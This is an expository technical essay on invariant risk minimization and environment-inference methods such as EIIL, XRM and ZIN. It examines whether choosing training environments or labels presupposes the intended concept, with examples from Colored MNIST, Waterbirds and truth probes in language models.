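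These results show that a partition can contain the information that determines which feature the method selects, but they don't show that whoever supplied the partition already had that information. For example, an archivist's office tags can determine the answer to a question the archivist never considered.

However, an accurate record of where each card came from does not by itself give the archivist enough reason to trust the tags. Partition B could also have come from cards that a machine sorted by shape. Suppose the machine misreads 20% of the digits in the first office and 30% in the second, and clerks in both offices use the wrong sticker on 15% of the cards. The counts then match the two columns for B exactly. Nobody looked at any feature to draw this partition, and shape is the only cause of the label, yet an invariance method will select colour. This happens because the offices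 differ in how cards get their labels rather than in what happens to the cards afterwards.

The archivist needs a reason to believe that both offices assign labels in the same way. She might have one if both use the same model of sorting machine, with the same settings and maintenance. She can know this without knowing whether the machine reads digits or colours. If it reads one of these and nothing else, she can use the tagged cards to find out which. A table like A means that it reads digits, and a table like B means that it reads colours. She would have supplied and justified the partition before she knew which feature was stable.

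## What the person who draws the partition must already know

The archivist could defend her division of the cards before she knew whether the machine read digits or colours. Evaluators who work with real data are seldom in quite that position. Some have already identified the feature they want to remove, and others know almost nothing about where their data came from. Whether an evaluator has smuggled in a concept depends on what she knew when she drew the partition, and her knowledge may be of three grades:

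- (a) She knows the unwanted feature and divides the data by it. For example, she sorts biographies so that gender predicts profession strongly in one environment and weakly in another.
- (b) She knows a source of variation but not which features vary with it. She divides X-ray scans by hospital because hospitals differ in equipment and staff, though she has never noticed the metal tokens on some of the scans.
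- (c) She knows only that the data have several sources. She has five folders of scans and no idea how they differ.

### A shortcut planted in advance

Grunenwald and colleagues knew the unwanted feature because they had planted it. In one experiment, a classifier had to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones. They flipped 20% of the training labels to make the text a weak enough predictor for a shortcut to compete with it. Then they assigned the code word "moon" to one class and "sun" to the other, and inserted one of the two into each review before common function words such as "the" and "of". The code word agreed with the label in 70% of the reviews in one training environment, in 90% in the other, and in none of the test reviews.

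A classifier that uses only the code word is therefore right 80% of the time in training and never in the test. ERM scored 81.4% on fresh reviews from the training conditions and 11.7% in the test, while IRM scored 75.8% and 67.2%.

They repeated this with news articles and film descriptions, and with two other ways of producing a shortcut. In one, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the code word. In the other, they discarded examples so that most of the remaining romances had long descriptions and most of the thrillers short ones. Each time they changed only the part of the process that produced the shortcut. For instance, they varied how closely the code word followed the hidden variable but kept that variable's influence on the label fixed. They note that IRM fails if this influence varies instead. They also kept the classes equally common in every environment. They designed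 the partition to satisfy premise 3 by keeping the relation between text and label fixed while the shortcut varied.

These experiments show that IRM can enforce an invariance that somebody has specified, but we learn nothing new from them about what makes a review helpful. Before training began, the researchers had already decided that "moon" has nothing to do with helpfulness. If IRM had kept the word, they would have concluded that IRM had failed, not that "moon" is a mark of a helpful review. As a rough test, a method can discover something about a concept, rather than enforce what somebody has specified, only if its result could have changed the evaluator's mind about which features belong to that concept.

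Enforcement can still be useful, for example to someone who does not want a recruitment tool to rely on gender. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained classifiers on real biographies to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physicians and nurses. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender more typical of their profession, and in the test data nobody did. Averaged over ten pairs, IRM raised test accuracy from 43.35% to 78.78%.

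But the researchers needed a record of each person's gender to build these environments. With the same record, they could have resampled the biographies so that men and women were equally common in each profession, and a model trained in the ordinary way would have gained much less from using gender. They did not compare IRM with methods that use such annotations directly, so the experiment doesn't show that an evaluator who already knows the unwanted feature gains anything by using an invariance method.

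### Divisions that nobody built for the purpose

IRM has a weaker record when the partition comes from an ordinary property of the data. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker, He and Belinkov on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Classifiers often learn to treat negation words as a sign of contradiction. When Dranker and colleagues used the genres of the texts as environments, IRM had limited benefits. It did better when they constructed environments that differed in how common a known bias was. Also in 2021, Koh and colleagues found that IRM did not consistently outperform ordinary training on a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts.

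This pattern supports the charge that the choice of environments presupposes the concept. The clearest successes come from evaluators who knew the shortcut in advance, when the method has the least to discover. A likely explanation is that genres differ in many ways, but not much in how strongly the relevant shortcuts predict the label. When Grunenwald and colleagues narrowed the gap in the shortcut's strength between their two environments, IRM's advantage tended to shrink.

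Still, a poor record does not prove that discovery is impossible. Suppose a radiologist divides scans by hospital, and the method rejects a patch in the corner of the image that she had no opinion about. When she looks at the patch, she finds the metal token. She did not use the token to draw her partition, and she has learned which part of the scan the classifier should ignore. The method might instead reject a mark in the lung that she took for a sign of pneumonia. She would then have to ask whether the mark is a poor sign or whether the hospitals diagnose pneumonia differently. Either result could change her mind, so by the rough test above she can discover something.

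The evaluator with five unexplained folders can't have built the concept into the partition, because she has no view about what the division will expose. But she also can't say why anyone should trust the result. Her folders may differ in how the scans were labeled, as the offices did in the version of partition B where a machine sorted by shape. If they do, the method would discard the feature she wanted.

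### What remains once colour is excluded

An evaluator who knows the unwanted feature supplies only the judgment that this feature does not belong to the concept, though she seems the most open to the charge of supplying the concept itself. On the cards, that judgment is enough to identify the concept, because a card has only two features and excluding colour leaves shape. An image of a handwritten digit also has a stroke width, a slant, a size and a position. If there are ten candidate features, a concept might depend on any of 1,023 non-empty sets of them, and excluding colour still leaves 511.

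The method also does not choose among the remaining sets in the way the evaluator would like. Suppose she wants a classifier that uses shape, and only colour varies between her environments. Suppose also that people who write the digits 5 to 9 tend to press harder, so that in both environments stroke width matches the label on 80% of the images and shape matches on 75%, with independent errors. IRM keeps both features because both are stable. When they disagree, stroke width is right 57% of the time, so the classifier follows stroke width. Its decisions are then the same as if it had ignored shape.

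The code-word experiments have the same gap. If long reviews tend to be more helpful, length predicted the label about equally well in both training environments, because the researchers varied only the code word. IRM could therefore use length whether or not anyone wanted it to. An evaluator could also exclude stroke width, then slant, then size, but she would need to know how many exclusions are enough.

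### More unwanted features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, answered this for a simple model. A label $y$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, with fixed probabilities. The process then draws two groups of features around averages that depend on the label:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

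The invariant features $z_c$ have the same averages $\mu_c$ and the same variance in every environment. The averages $\mu_e$ and the variance of the environmental features $z_e$ may change between environments. The classifier's input is $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, a mixture from which one could in principle recover both groups of features. There are $d_e$ environmental features and $E$ training environments.

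Suppose $f$ is linear and each environment supplies unlimited data. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only invariant features. If $E \leq d_e$ and the environments' averages are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some representation that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best predictor based on invariant features, so IRM will select the wrong representation.

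A further theorem covers representations that use environmental features and nothing else. Under the same condition on the averages, one of these satisfies the constraint. It also makes fewer errors than the best invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\,\tilde{\mu} > \frac{\lVert \mu_c \rVert}{\sigma_c},$$

provided that the classes are not too unbalanced. Here $\tilde{\mu}$ measures how strongly the chosen combination of environmental features is related to the label. Roughly, the unwanted combination has to separate the classes better than the wanted features do.

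A small example shows how features that are unstable individually can be stable together. Let $y = +1$ mean "cow" and $y = -1$ mean "camel", with the two equally common. A photograph has one wanted feature, shape, and two unwanted ones, tint and brightness, all with variance 1. For a cow, shape averages 1 in every environment. Tint and brightness average 2 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 2 in the second. For a camel, every average has the opposite sign.

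Tint alone fails the test because a given tint is stronger evidence for "cow" in the first environment than in the second. Brightness alone fails because it is stronger evidence in the second. But the sum of tint and brightness averages 3 for a cow in both environments, and a photograph's log-odds of "cow" are three times its sum in both. The sum is therefore a stable feature. It classifies 98.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 84.1% for shape. Shape and the sum together reach 99.0%, so IRM ranks that combination above shape alone. In a new environment where tint and brightness average −2 and −1 for a cow, the combination is right less than 7% of the time.

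A third training environment in which both unwanted features average 2 would expose their sum, which would average 4 there instead of 3. If both features averaged 1.5, the sum would still average 3 and the new environment would not expose it. Adding environments that repeat the same pattern therefore does not help, and the evaluator needs environments that differ in enough separate ways.

Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that with five wanted and five unwanted features, six suitable environments are enough and five are too few. The bound that Arjovsky and colleagues proved required more than seven. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the unwanted features in complex data to far outnumber the environments. The code-word experiments avoided this difficulty because their two environments varied a single planted shortcut.

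For non-linear mixtures, which are the realistic case for photographs, even knowing the number of environments is not enough to tell whether IRM will find the invariant predictor. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that agrees with the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data and has a tiny IRM penalty, but behaves like ERM in any environment sufficiently far from the training ones. They proved that such a predictor exists, but not that a given training run would find it.

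These theorems weaken the claim that an evaluator always recovers the concept she used to draw the partition. In the example, she may want the classifier to use shape, choose environments because tint and brightness vary between them, and still get a classifier that relies mainly on tint and brightness. To trust the result, she needs some reason to think that her environments vary in more ways than there are unwanted features, but she doesn't need a description of a cow's shape. For photographs, she will rarely have such a reason.

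### Labels, tests and tuning

If the partition does not contain the whole concept, much of the rest comes from the labels. Whoever labelled the photographs "cow" and "camel" applied the intended concept to each animal. In Colored MNIST, the labels came from the digits, apart from the added noise. In the example with thick strokes, the evaluator could correct the classifier without changing the partition, by going back to images where shape and stroke width predict different labels and relabelling the ones that noise had corrupted.

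The ranking of the methods also reflects a prior decision about which change matters. In all nine set-ups with planted or selected shortcuts, Grunenwald and colleagues found that ERM beat IRM by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points on fresh data from the training conditions. IRM won only once the shortcut reversed. A test in which the code word "moon" stayed reliable and the reviews became misleading would have favoured ERM, but nobody would run that test because nobody wants a model that just detects the code word.

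The same decision also enters, less visibly, through the choice of the penalty weight, $\lambda$. For these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues compared four values of $\lambda$ by accuracy on the test with the reversed shortcut and kept the one that most often did best. An evaluator who didn't know which shortcut would reverse could not have tuned the method this way.

Another of their experiments shows why this choice can matter. They put actors' names into film reviews so that Morgan Freeman usually appeared in positive ones and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A misleading name cut accuracy by 18.6 points with ERM, 14.6 points with IRM at $\lambda = 10$, and 4.9 points with IRM at $\lambda = 100$, though part of the improvement at $\lambda = 100$ came from opposite effects in the two classes cancelling out. Accuracy over all the test conditions was 73.9% for ERM, 74.5% for IRM at $\lambda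 = 10$, and 70.4% at $\lambda = 100$. Anyone choosing between the two penalties has to decide how much accuracy to give up to stop the classifier from using the names. That depends partly on whether an actor's name is ever legitimate evidence of what a reviewer thought, and the partition does not determine whether it is.

### True or widely believed

The hardest case is a concept that is most easily confused with what people believe about it. Suppose an evaluator wants a probe that tracks whether a statement is true rather than whether most people believe it. The two properties agree on most statements anyone would think to collect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris." To separate them, she needs statements on which they differ, and she has to know which of those are true.

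*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on statements of this kind. The models saw a series of obviously true or obviously false claims, each with its correct label, and then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that goes by what sounds true would fit all the labeled examples but get these questions wrong. During pre-training, the models switched abruptly, and more than once, between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true.

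The evaluators had to know about Mercury to write that test, so in one sense they supplied the answer, but only for one case. Astronomers found that answer by measuring how the planet turns and moves, and they didn't need a definition of truth to do it. A definition would give an answer for every statement, including the ones the evaluators can't judge. One true but widely disbelieved statement is enough to show that truth and common belief are different properties, although a probe needs more than one example to learn the difference.

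A probe may not need many labelled examples. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a probe ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. For GPT-2, a small language model, a simple probe built from 25 labelled examples scored 0.69, about 90% of its score with all the data.

The labels matter even more than the partition here. Suppose the evaluator has a collection of schoolbook statements, in which common belief is right 95% of the time, and a collection of quiz questions, in which it is right 40% of the time. If she labels the statements by whether they are true, truth has a stable relation to the labels across the two collections and common belief does not. If she keeps the same statements and partition but labels the statements by an opinion poll, the reverse holds.

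The result of one experiment depended on such a choice. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* includes a dataset in which a prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. It labels true statements in this dataset as lies, on the grounds that they violate what the user expects. The probe that scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth was trained on this dataset. Labelling the same statements by their literal truth would have reversed the probe's direction and raised its score to about 0.72. The paper states its labelling explicitly, and both choices are defensible, but its choice treats the intended concept as honesty towards the user, while the alternative treats it as truth.

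### Which datasets to contrast

Results about truth probes also depend on which datasets the evaluator chooses for training and testing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. One was trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y". On statements of the form "x is smaller than y", it was right 7% of the time in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% of the time in one with 70 billion. A classifier that saw only the wording was wrong every time, probably because the bigger number comes first in a true "larger than" statement and second in a true "smaller than" statement. Probes trained on both kinds of statement were right 97% of the time on translations from Spanish, where a classifier that saw only the wording did no better than guessing.

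The two tests used different statements, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding the second dataset. They do show how little the evaluator has to know. She needs some arithmetic and a suspicion about word order to pair the two kinds of comparison, but no theory of what true statements about numbers have in common with true statements about Spanish.

The person who draws the partition still has to think of each rival to truth, or happen to find a dataset that separates the two. One rival is the probability a model assigns to a statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a test in which examples in the prompt make the false answer more probable than the true one. Another rival is the model's own opinion. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may capture what the model believes, which can differ from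 what is correct.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested a third candidate, the beliefs of a character that the model is playing. For each of 15 characters, they compared two sets of statements that are false today, one that the character would have accepted and one that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through a luminiferous aether. The direction inside the model that separated the two sets was almost exactly at right angles to the direction that separated true statements from false ones (cosine −0.003). In that model, then, what a character would endorse is a different property from what the truth probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues still warn that the truth probe may be tracking coherence or likelihood.

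When probes fail to transfer between datasets, the evaluator has to decide whether the partition or the concept is at fault. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports widespread failures and takes them as evidence against a universal direction for truth. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, but that training on several datasets together raised the range to between 0.73 and 0.91 for all but the smallest instruction-tuned models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes from similar failures that a general direction does exist, but that training on one domain fails to find it. Its evidence is a probe trained on every domain at once, which shows that one direction can fit all the domains somebody chose to include. The paper warns that the probe may miss new kinds of deception.

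No contrast of this sort can rule out the rival concept "accepted by the best present sources". The evaluator's labels record what she and her sources believe, so on her list this concept coincides with "true". The list can contain a true statement labelled false only by mistake. An evaluator in Darwin's day would have labelled the statement about the aether true, and we label it false only with hindsight. For some questions, she can avoid this problem by writing down statements whose truth nobody yet knows and labelling them when the results come in. She can also invent the facts, so that she knows every correct label. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) does this by training models in a toy world where each subject has exactly one correct attribute, because natural text mixes truth up with style, topic and frequency.

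### Truth as what survives a change of context

Lopez-Paz, who treats invariance as a sign of truth, proposes a test that would not require the evaluator's verdicts. For a language model, an environment is the context in which someone asks the question, such as a persona, a discipline or a language. Given a patient's symptoms, the model might answer separately as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. It would then look for what its answers and their reasoning have in common, and decline to answer if it found no common core. This differs from asking the same question repeatedly and taking a majority vote, because the context changes each time. Lopez-Paz offers the procedure as a sketch and reports no experiments with it.

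Lopez-Paz also suggests that the model itself could propose the contexts by listing perspectives that might change the answer. Its answers could then lead to further contexts. This would reduce the influence of a human evaluator's preferences, but the contexts would not be independent of one another because they would all come from one model. He concedes that they can reveal when an answer depends on the question's framing but can't reveal an error that runs through the whole training corpus. To find such errors, he recommends other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

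A model trained on the physics of the 1870s could have answered as a lecturer, an encyclopedist or an instrument maker, and its answers would probably have included the aether every time. More newspapers and textbooks would not have helped, because they relied on the same physicists. Someone looking for better environments has to know which sources could have been wrong independently of each other. She can know this without knowing which sources were right, just as she can know that two newspapers printed the same agency report without knowing whether the report is true.

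The evaluator also needs some idea of which changes a true claim should survive. Lopez-Paz advises against using periods of time as environments when a model has to keep learning, because the method would discard new patterns as unstable. For example, a statement that names the current head of a government may be true this year and false next year, so a partition by year would reject it even if newspapers, encyclopedias and officials all agreed on it. To avoid that mistake, the evaluator has to know that governments change, but not who is in office.

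## Whether an algorithm can draw the partition instead

An evaluator who doesn't know how to divide her data into environments might have an algorithm do it, which researchers call environment inference. If the algorithm used only the data, nobody could accuse her of choosing environments that favour her own concept. But Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data alone cannot identify the stable features, so every such method has to add an assumption. The circularity charge then depends on whether that assumption is about the intended concept.

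### How EIIL splits the data

Creager and colleagues' method, Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), starts with a reference model, usually an ordinary classifier trained with ERM. EIIL freezes this model and searches for the division of the training data into two environments that makes the model look least invariant. It then trains a new classifier from scratch on those environments, using IRM or a similar method.

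The search runs the IRMv1 penalty in reverse. IRM holds the environments fixed and looks for a classifier with a small penalty, whereas EIIL holds the classifier fixed and looks for environments with a large one:

$$\mathbf{q}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{q}} \sum_{e} \Big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} q_i(e)\;\ell\big(w \cdot \tilde{\Phi}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|.$$

Here $\tilde{\Phi}$ is the reference model, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $N$ is the number of examples, and $q_i(e)$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to environment $e$. The search can freely set a separate probability for each example.

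If the reference model uses only colour, the largest penalty on the archive of 10,000 cards comes from putting the 8,500 cards whose colour matches their label in one pile and the other 1,500 in a second. The slopes of the risk are then about −0.26 and +1.47, compared with +0.087 and −0.087 for the two offices in partition A. Shape matches the label on 6,375 of the 8,500 cards and 1,125 of the 1,500, which is 75% in both piles, so an invariance method keeps shape and rejects colour. The archivist could have made the same piles by comparing each card's colour with its label, which is the comparison the reference model makes for her in EIIL.

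Proposition 1 of the EIIL paper generalises this. Let $z$ be the unwanted feature and $v$ the wanted one. If two environments differ in how often $z$ agrees with the label, a model that uses only $z$ violates the invariance condition as much as any model can. And for a model that uses only $z$, one division that produces the largest violation is

$$e_1 = \{(v, z, y) : y = z\}, \qquad e_2 = \{(v, z, y) : y \neq z\}.$$

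Other divisions can violate the condition just as much. Sorting the cards by label violates it, but also makes shape unstable. Colour is right 85% of the time in each of the two resulting piles, so both slopes are zero for a calibrated colour score, and the penalty in the formula therefore avoids this partition on the cards.

Creager and colleagues concede that someone must already know the unwanted feature or have a model that relies on it, but say ERM sometimes produces such a model, as it does on Colored MNIST. On that dataset, EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy without environment tags, compared with 65.5% for IRM with them. This is probably because the original environments differ by only ten percentage points in how often colour predicts the label correctly, while the inferred ones differ by up to a hundred.

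EIIL also helped on Waterbirds, whose pictures fall into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background. Accuracy on the worst group was 60.3% with ERM, 78.7% with EIIL, and 84.6% with a method that was given the true groups. The split worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early. They suspect that networks learn easy features such as background colour first, so a partly trained model relies more exclusively on the background.

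### The twin of Colored MNIST

Lin and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST and on a twin dataset, MCOLOR, which they generated by the second of the two card processes, where the label follows the colour. The unwanted feature is colour in Colored MNIST and shape in MCOLOR, and in the test data it agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Partition supplied? | Colored MNIST, test accuracy (%) | MCOLOR, test accuracy (%) |
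|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the intended feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL cannot adjust to the difference between the two datasets because it receives the same kind of pooled data from both. ERM learns colour each time, since colour is the better predictor. EIIL then separates the images whose colour matches their label from the rest, and the final classifier uses shape. Its training accuracy was similar on both datasets, at 72.5% and 74.0%, but shape is the correct feature on Colored MNIST and the wrong one on MCOLOR. ERM keeps using colour, so it fails on Colored MNIST and succeeds on MCOLOR. Only IRM, which had the environment tags, did well on both.

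EIIL can also fail when the intended concept stays the same but the labels become less noisy. Creager and colleagues randomly flipped different shares of the Colored MNIST labels. When they flipped more than 20%, colour was a better predictor than shape, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. Shape was the better predictor when they flipped fewer than 10%, so the reference model, trained with ERM, learned shape. EIIL then split the images by whether shape predicted the label correctly, and discarded shape, the feature it was meant to keep. EIIL did well at every noise level when Creager and colleagues replaced the trained reference model with a hand-written one that read only colour, but whoever writes such a model must already know that colour is the unwanted feature.

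### Cross-risk minimization

An evaluator can avoid writing a reference model by hand if she can stop training an ordinary one when it relies most on the shortcut. To find that moment, she usually needs a validation set whose groups someone has marked. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, object that this defeats the purpose, because the algorithm was supposed to discover those groups. The published figures for EIIL support them. Without annotated validation data, its worst-group accuracy fell from 78.7% to 64.5% on Waterbirds and from 77.8% to 41.7% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Both lower figures are below what Pezeshki and colleagues obtained from ERM without annotations.

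They also distrust the annotations. Annotation is costly, annotators have biases, and people may be unable to see a pattern that misleads a network. They think environments should expose whatever misleads the particular network in use, so they propose letting networks find the environments.

Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network also predicts labels for the half it was not trained on. When a confident prediction contradicts an example's label, XRM may change the label to match. With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label with probability 0.8. The other network then trains on the changed label, so the two networks reinforce each other's errors. If those errors come from a shortcut, the labels gradually shift from the original classes to the shortcut. Finally, XRM puts every example that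 either network gets wrong, judged by its original label, in one environment and the rest in the other. It chooses its settings by counting changed labels, which requires no group annotations.

With these environments, worst-group accuracy reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, close to the 88.0% and 88.7% that the same training method achieved with human annotations. But people still defined the groups on which Pezeshki and colleagues measured accuracy.

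They also tested XRM on four versions of Colored MNIST, which vary both the intended feature and the better predictor.

| Intended feature | Shape right in training (%) | Colour right in training (%) | ERM, test accuracy (%) | XRM, test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75 | 85 | 37 | 71 |
| Shape | 85 | 75 | 67 | 82 |
| Colour | 85 | 75 | 75 | 40 |
| Colour | 75 | 85 | 85 | 57 |

XRM beat ERM in both versions where shape was intended, including the one where shape was the better predictor. It therefore requires only that the networks learn the unwanted feature faster, whereas EIIL with an ERM reference model requires that feature to predict better. Where colour was intended, XRM lost to ERM both times. The first and last rows have the same pooled training data, and so do the middle two. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that someone with only the training data would not know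 whether to apply ERM or XRM. The evaluator no longer chooses environments, but she still has to choose between ERM and XRM, which on these data amounts to choosing between colour and shape.

### Learned transformations

Matymov and colleagues' framework, Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery (UAED), creates environments by transforming the data. It starts from a family of transformations with an adjustable parameter, such as the angle of rotation for an image of a digit. Each value of the parameter gives one environment. UAED learns a probability distribution over these values while it trains the classifier, so nobody has to choose two or three values in advance.

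On Colored MNIST, the parameter was the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. Standard IRM, trained at rates of 0.1 and 0.2, reached 66.8% test accuracy. The adaptive version settled on rates around 0.35 and reached 72.3%. On rotated digits, the adaptive version raised accuracy at the worst angle from 65.8% to 94.2%, though the standard method had trained on only two angles.

The learned distribution replaces only a small part of the evaluator's choice. The evaluator has to know that colour is a possible shortcut before she can build a control for the strength of the colour correlation. Matymov and colleagues list the need to specify the family of transformations as a limitation. Lopez-Paz describes every training environment as the result of one admissible transformation of the learning problem, and in UAED a person still decides which transformations are admissible. In the Waterbirds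 experiment, accuracy on the worst group of a validation set also determined when training stopped, so the experiment relied on the kind of annotation that Pezeshki and colleagues object to.

UAED also does not push towards revealing environments the way EIIL does. Its objective, as written, chooses the distribution to make the invariance penalty small, which is easy when the environments hardly differ. A further term keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting one. Without that term, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 67.5%, barely above standard IRM's.

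### Side information such as time or place

ZIN, the method of Lin and colleagues, assigns examples to environments to make the invariance penalty as large as possible, while training a classifier to keep it small. The assignment depends only on the recorded variable $Z$. If $Z$ is the date a photograph was taken, ZIN can group photographs by period, but unlike EIIL, it can't separate the green cards that match their labels from those that don't.

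In one simulation, the wanted feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the unwanted one agreed 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN received the time of each example and scored 85.4% in the worst test environment, almost the same as IRM given the true division (85.5%). ERM scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. Of the six settings, this was the only one in which the wanted feature was clearly the better predictor over the whole period, and the only one in which EIIL scored lower than ERM in the worst test environment.

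With real data, ZIN's score depended on the choice of $Z$. One task was to identify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements, with training data from outside Africa and test data from Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% when $Z$ was the location and 62.5% when it was a set of climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the fact that climate carries information about the type of land, which violates their conditions on $Z$.

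Lin and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise smiling in CelebA photographs, using data in which they had made smiling correlate with gender. They withheld the gender labels from ZIN but supplied up to seven other attributes, including youth, blond hair and eyeglasses. Worst-case accuracy rose from 47.6% with one attribute, the same as ERM, to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%. Lin and colleagues knew that gender was the shortcut when they picked the seven attributes, and blond hair is a clue to gender. High cheekbones, another of the seven, may partly be an effect of smiling, which would break the rule that $Z$ must not be an effect of the label.

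With ZIN, the evaluator therefore still has to make a choice, but she chooses a variable rather than which feature to reject. She needs a belief about how that variable is connected to the label, not about which feature is easier to learn. Whether the order of events could justify that belief is a separate question.

### Splitting without labels

*Decorr* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) looks for subsets of the data in which the input features are nearly uncorrelated with each other. It uses no reference model or recorded variable, and it ignores the labels. Liao, Wu and colleagues object that EIIL may put two examples with identical inputs in different environments merely because random noise gave them different labels.

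Dividing the data by the input alone can't single out a concept either, though it seems the most neutral option. Once the whole input is known, the environment adds no information about the label, so a classifier that uses every feature passes the invariance test. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, exact IRM would return the same predictor as ERM, including its use of shortcuts.

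Decorr's benefits must then come from limits on the classifier or the data. In one experiment, Liao and colleagues fitted a linear formula to data from a non-linear process. The average weight on the unwanted features fell from 0.68 with ERM to 0.30 with Decorr and IRM, and the test error fell from 2.24 to 1.85. The improvement is useful, but it depends on the formula being too simple to describe the data.

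### What networks learn first

EIIL in its usual form and XRM both depend on networks learning the unwanted feature first, or relying on it most. There is good evidence that this happens in the standard examples. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports that colour almost completely determined a network's output on Colored MNIST up to the second pass through the data. *Complexity Matters* (2024) points out that two-stage methods assume networks learn the two kinds of feature in separate phases, and that this assumption holds when the unwanted feature is trivial to learn compared with the other.

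LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a version of this for a small network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative alone. A third input is a shortcut that nearly always agrees with the label. Under standard training, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut works and to 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions stay common, the network eventually learns the correct rule without forgetting the shortcut. They describe the assumptions behind many existing methods as "tenuous".

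Another result states when the shortcut comes first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature is the faster one early in training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and wanted features in the input, and $\alpha$ measures how regularly the spurious feature accompanies its usual class. The spurious feature has to be about 1.11 times as strong as the wanted one if $\alpha$ is 0.95, and about 1.43 times as strong if $\alpha$ is 0.85.

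Strength in this sense is not a property of the concept, because it can change with the optimizer (the rule for updating a network's weights) or with the brightness of an irrelevant part of the image. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added a bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that identified the digit. They trained networks on these images with two optimizers, stochastic gradient descent, which is standard, and Muon, which is newer. When the pixel and digit disagreed, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent mostly classified the image by the digit, and the one trained with Muon mostly classified it by the pixel. As they made the pixel brighter, Muon went from worse than stochastic gradient descent to better at recognizing the digit alone.

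The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a network as learning the rule that gives the shortest description of its training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus the number needed to correct its errors, which grows in proportion to the number of examples. If the rule for reading the digit takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the rule for reading the colour, but saves 0.1 bits per label, the network should switch from colour to digit at about 20,000 examples. Across the paper's experiments, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

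In one of their set-ups, the unwanted feature was harder to learn than the digit. They added watermarks that revealed which environment an image came from, and a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, while those trained on more data relied on the watermarks. If an evaluator chose a network trained on a moderate amount of data as the reference model, EIIL would discard the digit.

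### Is "the easier feature is the unwanted one" an assumption about the concept?

The assumption combines two claims. One is that a given network learns colour before shape on given images. This is an empirical claim, which anyone can test by checking how the partly trained network classifies images where colour and shape disagree. The test doesn't require deciding which feature is intended.

The other claim is that the feature the network learns first is not the intended one. Measuring learning speed cannot support this claim. Colored MNIST and MCOLOR have the same pooled distribution, and the network learns colour first in both, but colour is unwanted in only one of them. So the claim is a presupposition about the concept.

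The intended feature might still usually be the harder one to learn. Researchers could check this by collecting many tasks in which people agree on the intended feature and counting how often it was harder. The count might justify a reasonable bet about a new task. But the usual benchmarks are a poor sample, because researchers select or build them to show ordinary training failing, so the feature a network tends to learn in them is nearly always unwanted. A fair count would also have to include tasks in which a network learns the intended rule straight away.

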